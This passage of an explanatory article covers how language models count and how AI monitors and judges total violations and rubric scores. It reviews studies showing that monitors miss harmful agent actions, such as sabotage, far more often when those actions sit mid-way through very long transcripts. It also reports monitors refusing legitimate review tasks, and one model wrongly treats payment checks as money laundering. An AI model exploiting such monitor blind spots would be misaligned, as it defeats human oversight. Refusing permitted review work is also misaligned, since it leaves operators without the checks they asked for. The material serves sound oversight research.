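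At least one deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also keeps a useful count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how it decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, up to at least 150, and compares it with the usual line width. By the third line of a text, it generally predicts the breaks in the right places. When the researchers replaced the model's internal signal for the current count with one for a different count, the predicted line break changed accordingly.

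However, that count is approximate. Probes (simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors) typically missed the true number of characters by about five. That is often precise enough to judge whether the next word fits on the line, but a company whose review threshold is 10 violations needs more precision.

### Retrieving records one by one

Shan and colleagues examined what changes inside a model when it reasons before it answers. Each of their scattered records gives one city's score in an audit, and the surrounding text comes from essays by the programmer Paul Graham. Two of the larger models show how text length affects accuracy with and without reasoning. These are their averages over counts from 1 to 20:

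| Model | Up to 20K tokens, no reasoning | Up to 20K, reasoning | Up to 100K, no reasoning | Up to 100K, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 47.7% | 98.0% | 29.1% | 72.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8% | 98.8% | 39.7% | 87.6% |

Reasoning didn't help in every case. When a 100,000-token text contained a single record, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 without reasoning and 14 times with it. Twelve of the reasoning answers hit the output limit, most of them while repeating phrases.

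Shan and colleagues measured the internal activity of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on texts of about 10,000 tokens. When the models answered without reasoning, the attention heads most involved in finding records spread their attention over nearly all of them at once, with an effective coverage of about 80% in both models. Switching off these heads in Qwen changed its count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4% for the same number of randomly chosen heads.

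The resulting internal count is imprecise. Shan and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict the position of each of ten records from the model's vector at the end of that record. For Qwen without reasoning, the classifier was right 46% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In reasoning mode, the model lists the records as it finds them, and the classifier was right 98% of the time when it used the vectors at the ends of these list entries. This comparison used only texts for which the written list was complete, correct and numbered in order. The written numbers probably make the positions easier to recognise, so the true gap may be smaller.

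Larger totals were also harder to tell apart. At the point where the models answer without reasoning first, the ratio of noise to the gap between neighbouring totals was about eight times as large for totals of 8 to 10 as for totals of 1 to 3, mostly because the gaps were smaller. Averaging would produce the same pattern, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is the cause.

In reasoning mode, attention concentrates on the next record just before the model writes it down. Shan and colleagues tested whether the model tracks its place internally by using lists without numbers and copying the internal state from one entry into the position of the entry before it. If the model used this state to find its place, it should skip a record. Qwen skipped one in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers instead copied an entry's own state back into place, Qwen skipped a record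 in 0 trials and Gemma in 2.

The final total then comes from the list. Once the list was complete, blanking out the models' internal representations of the original records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Blanking out the list reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. A violation missing from the list will therefore probably be missing from the total too.

### How small errors add up

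A list is only as good as its entries. Suppose the model misses each record with probability g, each miss is independent of the others, and nothing else goes wrong. The chance of a correct count for N records is then

(1 − g)^N

If g = 0.01, the chance is 0.99^12 ≈ 89% for 12 records and 0.99^200 ≈ 13% for 200.

For the refund transcript, N depends on what the model has to list. If the violations are obvious and it lists only those, N is 12. If it has to look up and judge all 400 refunds, N is 400 and the chance of making no errors is about 2%. To raise that chance to 90%, g would have to be about 1 in 3,800.

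The company's decision can still be right when the count is slightly off, since 11 of the 12 violations are enough to trigger a review. If the monitor reports no false violations, the review takes place 99% of the time when g = 0.01, but only 66% of the time when g = 0.1.

Shan and colleagues tested a version of the formula with an added chance of failure that doesn't depend on the number of records. They fitted g separately for each text length and predicted accuracy for counts left out of the fit. The typical prediction error had a median of 3.6 percentage points across their 12 model comparisons. But their largest count was 20, so the figure for 200 records is an extrapolation. They also inferred g from wrong answers rather than observing individual misses, and a good fit doesn't show that the misses are independent.

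The value of g also rises with the length of the text. When Shan and colleagues fitted this trend on texts of up to 20,000 tokens and extrapolated it to texts of 25,000 to 100,000, the predictions were typically off by 44 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B. A company that measures its monitor's error rate on short transcripts shouldn't assume the same rate for a transcript of 120,000 tokens.

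Lists can also contain extra entries, which the formula leaves out. When Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 count step by step, it once inserted a number that wasn't in the input and answered 7 instead of 6. On longer lists, it often wrote a Python program it couldn't run, then made up the output.

### Counting identical items

To list records one by one, a model needs some way of telling which ones it has already covered. In the experiments by Shan and colleagues, every record named a different city, so a model could tell the records apart by city. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, removed such cues by asking 205 models to count identical items, such as repeated letter "a"s separated by commas. They measured the length at which each model stopped giving exact answers most of the time. The median was 50 items and the best result was 627.

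Among 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on changed this counting limit by a median of zero, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan think this is because a note such as "30 so far" is useless if the model can't find the thirtieth item again. Three of the models could handle other long tasks well beyond their counting limits when they could write down the running value and look it up.

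Accuracy also falls more abruptly than the formula above predicts. Under (1 − g)^N, the number of items would have to grow about sevenfold for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. In Dai and Fan's measurements, accuracy typically fell that far as the number of items grew by no more than a tenth of the model's limit. Many wrong answers were round numbers or differed from the truth by a round number. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors. Independent misses would produce many different small errors.

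In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical explanation of why models miscount repeated tokens. They prove, under an assumption about how position information fades with distance, that the final vectors for n and n + 1 repetitions become arbitrarily close as n grows. Models compute with limited numerical precision, so at some point they can't distinguish the two inputs. When the researchers tested Gemini 1.5, it often answered "100" for long sequences. Repetition can't be the only cause, though, because the six open-weight models that Dai and Fan examined internally did worse when the items to count were mixed with others.

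Most refunds are easy to tell apart by customer, amount and time, but automatic retries may not be, since a payment system can log the same failed call dozens of times in identical lines. Numbering each call in the log would probably make them easier to count.

### Counts that don't reach the answer

Several studies from 2026 recovered the correct total from models' internal vectors, which shouldn't be possible if models miscount because averaging destroys the total. The studies used linear probes, which predict the count from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. The researchers fit the weights on some inputs and tested them on others.

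*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven open-weight models on lists of 3 to 15 items, asking for the length without any reasoning. On lists of common words, OLMo 2 32B was right 30% of the time, while a probe on its last layer was right 96% of the time. When the models answered wrongly, the probes still recovered the true length in 85% to 96% of cases. Qwen 2.5 32B was always right about lists of 10 common words but almost always wrong about lists of 11, which it tended to count as 12.

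Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, located the part of the network that produces wrong counts. When asked to count ten repetitions of "apple", Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, but it answered correctly if commas separated the words. In the three models that failed, an MLP about 85% to 93% of the way through the network wrote the wrong number, and switching it off changed the wrong answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, report a similar pattern when models count letters in a word. The early and middle layers contain the information, but the last layers lower the probability of the correct answer.

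Garcia traced part of the problem to the final stage, which turns the last vector into a token. Qwen3-8B had to count up to nine things mentioned in a passage. Even when restricted to the nine digits, it was right 13.7% of the time, while a probe reading the model's vectors was right 98.7% of the time. The direction that encodes the count in those vectors is almost perpendicular to the directions the final stage uses for digits, so a change in the count barely affects which digit the model outputs. Retraining only the digit part of that stage raised accuracy to 60.7% when the output was restricted to digits, but accuracy fell from 7.2% to 0% when the model wrote freely. A small retraining of the attention layers achieved 83.1% in free writing, so the final stage wasn't the only cause of the errors.

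A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the signal the probe reads, or even that the signal is a count. In a list where every item counts, the total equals the length, so a probe might be reading the position of the last token. Dai and Fan checked for this by mixing the target items with others, and found that count and length could be read separately. When they changed the readable count signal at the final token, the models' answers stayed the same. Shifting the signal at all the item positions changed the answers in three of the six models.

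A vector can carry a good estimate of the count and still not separate 11 from 12. In the experiments by Shan and colleagues, a linear probe explained 91% of the variation in Qwen3-8B's running count without reasoning, but the classifier identified the exact position less than half the time for the same model.

### Is there a common cause?

The theorems describe how a model can fail to form a precise count, while the probing studies describe counts that form but don't reach the output. Both can be true at different lengths. Most of the probing studies used counts of 15 or fewer, where one more item still changes an average by a fairly large amount. Dai and Fan's results connect the two sets of findings. Below a model's limit, a probe on the early layers gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. Beyond the limit, the signal in the early layers still rose with the true count, but more slowly,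 and no layer they examined gave the exact count. In the last layer, the signal fell as the count rose.

For lists, letters and repeated words alike, researchers found a correct count that later layers failed to pass on. The details vary widely by model. On identical lists, Llama models tended to undercount, while OLMo's errors clustered on a few middle-sized numbers. Qwen and Gemma 27B both tended to replace odd lengths with even ones, but reversing and halving the output of one late MLP fixed 20% to 25% of these errors in Qwen and about 5% in Gemma. Ait Hou and colleagues also found that lists of random strings were easier to count than lists of common words, even though random strings take about four times as many tokens per item. Tokenization, a common explanation for letter-counting errors, therefore doesn't explain the models' errors on lists.

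Listing the items also affects the tasks differently. When Ait Hou and colleagues had three of the models list the items before answering, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. Listing improves accuracy for records scattered through a text too, but typically not for identical items. This suggests that similar errors have several causes, so a fix for one model or task may well do nothing for another.

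A monitor's work is most like the scattered records, where the count was already imprecise before the model began its answer. The evidence about models' internals comes mainly from open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the strongest current models fail in the same way. Newer models can count further, and Claude Fable 5 got nearly all its counts of identical items exactly right up to 317. If a model can tell refunds apart, it can list them in writing, which at least gives the company something to check, and a program can add them up.

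## How often monitors miss violations in long agent transcripts

A program can add up only the violations that the monitor has noticed, and monitors tend to notice fewer in long transcripts. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave language models deliberately simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, and found that the models became less reliable, though unevenly, as the input grew. Martin and Roger measured the same kind of decline in monitors in *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026).

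### After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used any longer than 100,000. Martin and Roger asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer true or false to whether a coding session contained harmful actions, such as sabotage or deception. The monitors' instructions resembled those Anthropic uses for its own automated reviews.

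In the main test, each monitor read a session containing a subtle harmful action, first with nothing before it and then after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. The monitors missed the action 2 to 30 times more often in the long version.

That range doesn't give the monitors' recall. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a monitor whose miss rate rose thirtyfold must have missed at most 3.3% of the actions in the short version, while one whose miss rate doubled could have missed up to half. A monitor that goes from 1% to 30% is as good on long transcripts as one that goes from 15% to 30%. The largest ratios may therefore belong to monitors that are excellent on short transcripts, and a company should care more about the miss rate at the length of its own transcripts than about the ratio.

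Martin and Roger also tested the three monitors on more obvious harmful actions in the middle of long transcripts. All three were much worse at detecting these actions in long transcripts than in short ones, and none caught every action in the long transcripts.

### Position and reasoning

Monitors did worst when the harmful action came in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 tokens of harmless activity before the subtle action and 100,000 after it, a monitor without reasoning mode caught it 5% of the time. Opus 4.6 with reasoning also lost recall, but far less. Monitors also did worst on obvious actions when these came in the middle, and the effect was again stronger without reasoning.

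A monitor that misses more violations in some parts of a transcript than in others could give a wrong picture of how an agent's behavior changed over time. Suppose an agent breaks a rule at a steady rate through a very long session. A monitor that overlooks more violations in the middle would report a dip followed by a rise. If the company had updated the agent halfway through, it might wrongly blame the update for the rise.

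More reasoning usually improved recall, but Opus 4.6 didn't use its larger reasoning budget, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger budget in the test with 800,000 tokens of earlier activity. Extra reasoning made little difference to GPT-5-nano on long OOLONG documents, but a monitor can find one harmful action without labelling every entry.

Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model to keep the false positive rate below 2% on harmless transcripts, but they didn't measure the rate precisely. One monitor may therefore catch more violations than another only because it answers "true" more readily. For this reason, they consider comparisons of the same monitor at different transcript lengths more reliable than comparisons between monitors.

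True-or-false answers also don't show why recall fell. The monitor may no longer be able to tell harmful sessions from harmless ones, or it may have become less likely to flag any session. If it gave a suspicion score instead, a company could deal with the second problem by lowering the threshold for long transcripts.

Each harmful action in these tests took up only a short part of the session. Martin and Roger expect that actions spread over the whole transcript could be even harder to detect. The three $180 refunds that one customer collected in the refund transcript, $540 in total, would be an example.

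### Checking more often, reminders and training

One of the three remedies Martin and Roger tested was to run the monitor at several points in the session, each time on the whole transcript so far. A harmful action is then recent in at least one check. Recall improved as the checks became more frequent.

Frequent checks greatly increase the amount of reading, because each check rereads the earlier text. Checking the refund transcript after every one of its 400 actions would mean reading about 24 million tokens, or 200 times the transcript's length. Checking after every 50 actions would take eight calls and 540,000 tokens, or 4.5 times its length.

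Repeated checks also don't produce a count by themselves. A true-or-false monitor that has found one unapproved refund should answer "true" at every later check, whether the agent has broken the rule once or 12 times. If the monitor lists violations instead, the lists from different checks will overlap, and the company has to merge the duplicates. Each extra check also adds another chance of a false alarm.

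The second remedy was to add a reminder after each tool call in the transcript to look for harmful actions. This helped with obvious actions, but not with subtle ones that had 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on either side.

For the third, Martin and Roger fine-tuned an older model, GPT-4.1, on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens. Training on obvious harmful actions greatly improved detection of very similar actions, but made no statistically significant difference to detection of subtle ones. They also trained the model on generated business records, such as a log of company spending with a policy on which purchases needed approval, a task close to the refund rule. This slightly improved detection of the obvious actions but worsened detection of the subtle ones, and attempts to make the records more varied didn't help.

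Martin and Roger think neither set of training data is good enough for a real monitor. For a company that can't retrain its monitor, more frequent checks look like the most useful of the three remedies, at least if the company only needs to know whether something went wrong.

### Monitors that hold up and monitors that don't

Transcript length doesn't affect all monitors equally. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested seven models on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. The monitor had to decide whether an assistant had revealed one customer's private data to another. A single transcript never contained enough evidence to tell, so Xu gave the monitor two runs of the same request, with different private data in the background, and a rule for comparing them.

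Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved. Guessing gives 50%. Two models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points between the shortest and longest sessions. Both had been near-perfect on short sessions, and nothing in those results predicted the drop. The other five models stayed about the same or improved by up to 9 points.

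According to Xu, none of the seven models follows the smooth curve of their average accuracy. That average was 90.0% on single exchanges and 86.3% on sessions of 16 turns, which makes it look as if every monitor declines mildly.

Xu's sessions were synthetic, most of the models are now old, and checking whether two runs give the same value is much simpler than reading a supervisor's messages. With only seven models tested, the share that collapsed could easily be different in another sample. But two counterexamples are enough to show that good results on short sessions don't guarantee good results on long ones, so a company has to test its own monitor on transcripts as long as those it will read.

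The newest models can be extremely accurate on some tests of this kind. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports on monitors that had to identify groups of planted messages in harmful conversations. GPT-6 Astra named exactly the right messages in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations. It wasn't told how many there were, so it also had to get the number right. Claude Fable 5.1 was correct in all 1,779 conversations it judged, but it refused to judge the other 741.

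These figures probably don't apply to reviewing 800,000 tokens of an agent's work, which is a different task from finding planted messages in a conversation. They are still a reason to expect better recall from current models than from the three Martin and Roger tested.

Refusals also become misses if a company's software treats them as "no violation found". A monitor with Fable 5.1's record would then catch only 71% of the cases, even though none of its answers were wrong.

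### Customer service and company rules

Most of the harmful actions described so far would worry any company, but an unapproved refund is a violation only under a particular company's rules. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on company-specific rules in 318 simulated customer-service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance. The conversations averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. For every turn, the monitor had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it.

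These are the ranges across the three industries for some of the models:

| Model | Violating turns flagged | Conversations with every turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The last column is a strict measure because it also requires the monitor to identify the right guideline for each turn. A monitor can fail it and still report the right number of violations.

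The errors seem to cluster in certain conversations. In healthcare, Gemini 3 Pro flagged 94.8% of violating turns and was fully correct on 92.4% of compliant ones. Each conversation had about four violating and twelve compliant turns, so if errors were independent, roughly 30% of conversations would have no mistakes, but 57% had none. A company may therefore get accurate counts for most sessions and poor counts for a few difficult ones, where the average error would understate the problem.

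Yang and colleagues manually reviewed 256 cases in which GPT-5 had missed a violation. In 180 of them, it had judged the turn under the wrong guideline. In another 41, it had accepted behaviour that was similar but not equivalent to what the guideline required, such as continuing the conversation instead of transferring the customer to a person. It had overlooked important evidence in only 33, but these conversations are short, so there was little text in which to overlook it. In the refund transcript, a monitor could likewise find a $260 refund, read the supervisor's message about a different one, and accept it as approval, which none of the remedies for long transcripts would prevent.

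Monitors probably catch a larger share of everyday violations than these recall figures indicate, because the researchers created violations and selected for ones that an automated judge had missed.

Fine-tuning worked much better here than it did for Martin and Roger. After training on 1,400 airline examples, the small Qwen model flagged more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries. The same process produced the training examples and the test conversations, which may explain part of the gain. The study did not test the model on long sessions.

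### Too much suspicion

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations on transcripts of varying length, in which an agent pays a user's debts to friends. The monitor gave each session a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted the average score of the compliant sessions from that of the rule-breaking ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this difference shrank to about zero in sessions of more than 50,000 tokens. The decline was especially sharp for rules that only several payments together would break, such as a refund company's $500 limit. For some other rules, such as a ban on using certain funds, the difference was small at every length.

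Besides missing violations, monitors sometimes gave compliant sessions higher scores than rule-breaking ones when sessions were longer than 30,000 tokens. A company that reviewed every session above a fixed score might still catch most violations, but it would also review many compliant sessions. Martin and Roger found that long transcripts made monitors miss more violations, while *Paranoid Monitors* found monitors suspicious of harmless activity. The studies used different models, tasks and transcript lengths, so both findings may hold for the monitors tested.

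The prompt may have caused part of the second result. It was a general request for anything that would concern the user. It didn't specify the payment rule, and it included the sentence "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious." That instruction would give a monitor good reason to ignore an unapproved refund. Scores improved when the monitor first extracted the facts into a ledger, a method covered in a later section.

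Refusals also occurred in this test. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge between 80% and 100% of the sessions with linked payments, depending on session length. The researchers think it often mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.

### One violation or twelve

In most of these tests, the monitor decides whether a session contains a violation, so it can answer correctly after finding one. The customer-service part of the tests by Nagarajan and colleagues is similar, since the monitor had to decide whether a transcript complied with a given policy. To count violations, a monitor must find all of them. *CompliBench* comes closer to a counting test because it labels every turn, so one could add up the flags, but its conversations are short. The earlier test in which models counted events in agents' records used ordinary logged events, which need no judgment about rules.

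In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) asked models to find every violation in complete agent logs. The agents delivered packages, cooked meals or measured temperatures in simulated environments, under rules such as delivering one package before another. In controlled experiments, the models' accuracy fell markedly as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew.

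That distance matters more for some of the refund company's rules than for others. A supervisor's approval is in the same record as the refund, but a customer's first and third refunds may be hundreds of actions apart.

Alamdari and colleagues scored the lists of violations with F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. F1 doesn't measure how far off the total number of violations is. A monitor that misses two violations and wrongly flags two compliant actions has the right total, but its F1 is lower than that of a monitor that only misses two violations and so has the wrong total.

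Nobody seems to have published a test in which monitors count many violations of a company rule in transcripts of several hundred thousand tokens. For now, we have to use monitors' recall (the share of violations they find) to estimate how accurate their counts would be.

Take the 12 unapproved refunds, and suppose the monitor raises no false alarms and misses each violation independently of the others. A review requires more than 10 violations, so the monitor has to find at least 11:

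| Recall | Average number found | Chance of triggering the review |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11.4 | 88% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 27% |
| 50% | 6.0 | 0.3% |

Rounded to whole numbers, the typical counts are 11, 10 and 6, and only the count of 11 leads to a review. Even at 95% recall, the company would fail to review about one such session in eight. It would need about 97% recall to reduce that to one in 20.

The same monitors would look nearly perfect if they were asked only whether this transcript contains a violation. A monitor with a recall of 50% has a 99.98% chance of finding at least one of the 12 violations. A company that tests only whether its monitor flags the right sessions could therefore not know that the monitor misses half of the violations in them.

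These recall values are examples, since none of the studies measured recall on a transcript like this one. This transcript is 120,000 tokens long, much shorter than the longest ones Martin and Roger used, so their lowest recall figures shouldn't apply to it directly.

### Why length matters here

Chen and colleagues found that the number of items affects totals much more than text length does. Length could still greatly affect a monitor's recall, because their models were given numbered items and filler that was easy to ignore, whereas a monitor has to recognise for itself which actions deserve attention.

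The harmless activity in Martin and Roger's test was real work by a coding agent, with many commands and edits for the monitor to judge. Their long transcripts therefore contained more actions as well as more text, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. Another test could separate them by keeping the number of actions fixed and lengthening the tool results.

### Recall figures from AI companies

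Anthropic and OpenAI test the monitors of their internal agents on artificial transcripts that contain harmful actions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reviews their published results. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flagged 90% of the harmful transcripts and a filter passed on 80% of those, reviewers would see only 72% of the harmful transcripts.

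OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI points out that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases, and concludes that outsiders can't judge how effective either company's monitoring is overall. It recommends that companies make their tests as close to real attacks as possible, and publish the share of test transcripts that reach human review and the share that reviewers then escalate. Martin and Roger's results are a reason to report those shares separately for short and long transcripts.

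## How judges total rubric points and count errors

Judges also produce totals. A judge that grades a support session against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) gives the session a point total. A judge that reviews a translation, a program or an agent's transcript may report the number of errors. A judge that compares two systems' outputs on hundreds of tasks produces a win count for each system.

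A rubric with 20 criteria calls for 20 verdicts, so a missing one is easy to notice. When the judge lists errors, it has to find them itself, and because the list has no fixed length, an incomplete list looks the same as a complete one. When the judge picks winners in comparisons, the program that runs them can keep the tally, so the total is wrong only if some of the judge's preferences are wrong.

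### Marking errors and adding errors

A judge makes a marking error when it gets a criterion wrong, and an adding error when it gets the total of its own marks wrong. Suppose the refund company grades its agent's sessions on 20 criteria worth one point each, and a session needs 16 points to pass. If the judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that every mark is right is

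0.95^20 ≈ 36%

and the expected number of wrong marks is 20 × 0.05 = 1.

Wrong marks sometimes cancel out. A session that meets exactly 16 criteria, just enough to pass, gets the right total 42% of the time. Its total is too low 49% of the time, because 16 criteria can wrongly lose a point and only four can wrongly gain one. The session then fails even when the points are added correctly. A session that meets 18 criteria fails only about 5% of the time.

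Now suppose the judge marks all 20 criteria correctly, 16 of them as met, but reports a total of 15. The session fails, although 16 is enough to pass. Tests by Chen and colleagues showed that models sometimes label every item correctly but report the wrong total. A program that counted the verdicts would have returned 16, but it would not correct marking errors.

Real judges are often less accurate than 95%. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists scored 100 agent transcripts on 1,080 rubric items in all, and the judge's scores matched theirs exactly on 91.8% of the items. At that rate, all 20 scores on a 20-item rubric would be right only 18% of the time.

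In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 2,458 yes-or-no questions about whether an output met a criterion. The best balanced accuracy was 94.7% on research reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 89.4% on coding-agent transcripts (GPT-5.4). Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, respectively, against the final labels, so the best judges did about as well as people.

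Marking errors don't always cancel, because a judge may tend to err in one direction. On the coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict judge lowers the scores of most sessions, so if a company replaced it with a lenient one, its agent's scores would rise even though the agent hadn't changed.

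A judge can also notice an error and fail to deduct points for it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared judges with experts who graded students' solutions to maths problems. In two of the cases it describes, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too high a score.

### Computing the score outside the model

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health advice, never asks the judge for a total. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The judge decides only whether a reply meets one criterion, and a program then calculates the score:

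score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the parent when to seek urgent care, 5 for asking the baby's age, 3 for mentioning fluids and −6 for suggesting an unsafe dose of medicine. A reply that asks the age and mentions fluids scores 8/18, or 44%. If it also suggests the unsafe dose, it scores 2/18, or 11%.

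A reply can score below zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the program averages the scores of all conversations before limiting the result to between 0 and 1. Every conversation counts equally in the average, however many criteria it has.

This design requires many calls. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used it to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written answers to medical searches and sent GPT-4.1 a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria.

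A design that uses less compute has the judge mark all the criteria in one call and leaves only the adding to a program. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) does this with rubrics of 16 to 77 criteria. The judge returns an identifier, a score and a short reason for each criterion, and a formula applies the weights. This prevents addition errors, and a program can easily check for missing entries, but one verdict can still influence the next.

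Code can check some criteria without a model, and it counts words the same way every time. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 types of instruction that code can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times.

Judges are much less reliable at such checks. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested four models on criteria that limit a quantity, and accuracy ranged from 68.7% for GPT-4o to 88.6% for o3-mini. These test items were harder than average because the researchers had discarded the criteria on which a panel of judges readily agreed.

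Code can miscount too. A case-insensitive search for "AI", for example, will also match the letters in "said". Code also can't assess whether a reply showed empathy, so most rubrics need both a script and a judge. For the refund agent, a script could check that each reply stays under a word limit, while a judge decides whether the explanation was clear.

### One call or many

When a model marks each criterion in a separate call, it gives each verdict without seeing the others, but it has to reread the text each time. Whether separate calls improve accuracy seems to depend on the text.

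Pan and colleagues found a large benefit from marking each criterion in a separate call. When the judges wrote out their reasons, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% when it marked the whole checklist at once. An older Qwen model scored 77.4% and 69.9%. The test probably exaggerates the difference because it includes only criteria on which one-call marking had already proved unreliable. To find hard cases, the researchers had four judges mark whole checklists in one call and kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed.

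Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two methods in judges whose verdicts train other models to answer medical and scientific questions. How a judge marks, including how many criteria it scores per call, substantially affected both the quality of its verdicts and the performance of the trained models, though better verdicts didn't always produce better models.

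Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found little difference in accuracy between the two methods. They had three low-priced judges mark 1,021 texts against rubrics with about 2 to 10 criteria each, and compared the verdicts with human ones. Separate calls required 5,003 requests, and one call per rubric required 1,021. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy changed when the judge marked the whole rubric at once:

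| Judge | Cost, separate calls | Cost, one call per rubric | Accuracy change | Accuracy change without the essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | +0.3 | +1.2 |

The essays are by people learning English, and all three judges graded them more harshly than the human raters did. Luna and Gemini were about 6 points more accurate on these essays when they marked the whole rubric at once, partly because they graded less harshly. In most of the other comparisons, the two methods were about equally accurate or the difference was too uncertain to interpret.

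Making nearly five times as many requests less than doubles the cost, because most of the money pays for the judge's reasoning and explanations, and the judge writes some for every criterion either way.

That ratio wouldn't hold for an agent's transcript. In seven of the nine test sets, no text was longer than 1,114 words. The refund transcript is 120,000 tokens long, so 20 separate calls would read 2.4 million tokens. Some providers charge less for text at the start of a prompt if an earlier prompt began the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text, so this discount almost never covered the text. A company could put the transcript first and the criterion last, which should make separate calls much cheaper.

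Separate calls also seem to help most on long transcripts. Peng and colleagues varied the number of criteria per call for six models on a fifth of their benchmark. On research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens, adding criteria had a small and sometimes positive effect. On coding transcripts, which averaged 49,000 tokens, every model became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by 10 points or more. The evidence for one criterion may be scattered over many tool calls, so a judge given five criteria has to find five such sets of evidence in a single call.

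Judges may be able to handle much larger batches of criteria when grading research reports. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) put about 100 criteria for a financial report into one prompt and ran it three times. In 91% of cases, the judge gave the same verdict all three times. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge could misread a criterion the same way each time.

Repeating the call and taking a majority vote reduces only the errors that vary from run to run. Peng and colleagues got most of the benefit from three to five votes, and the gains were larger on transcripts than on reports. A different model might correct errors that one judge makes every time, but the evidence is mixed. Three leading models shared only about a fifth of their errors on the coding transcripts. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that combining several judges was never significantly more accurate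 than using the best one alone.

The choice of method also affects how much scores depend on the judge. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same set of responses. Scores ranged from 55% to 80% when each judge marked the checklist in one call without giving reasons, and from 62% to 74% when the judges used separate calls and wrote reasons. With a pass mark of 70%, changing the judge could still change the result.

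### Finding every error

A rubric tells the judge where to look, but a judge counting the errors in a text has to find them all itself. Translation reviewers often use MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which they mark each error as minor or major and a formula adds up the penalties, commonly 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Two major and three minor errors total 13 points. If the judge misses one of the major errors, the total drops to 8, and the formula can't reveal the omission.

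*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges on transcripts of agents answering research questions or fixing software. The judges had to give the type and location of every error. Four experts marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts, an average of 5.7 per transcript, including invented facts, wrong tool choices and ignored instructions.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and type of 18% of the errors in the research transcripts and 5% in the software transcripts. For location alone, the figures were 55% and 24%. A judge can still count an error that it gives the wrong type, so its totals may be better than the joint figures suggest.

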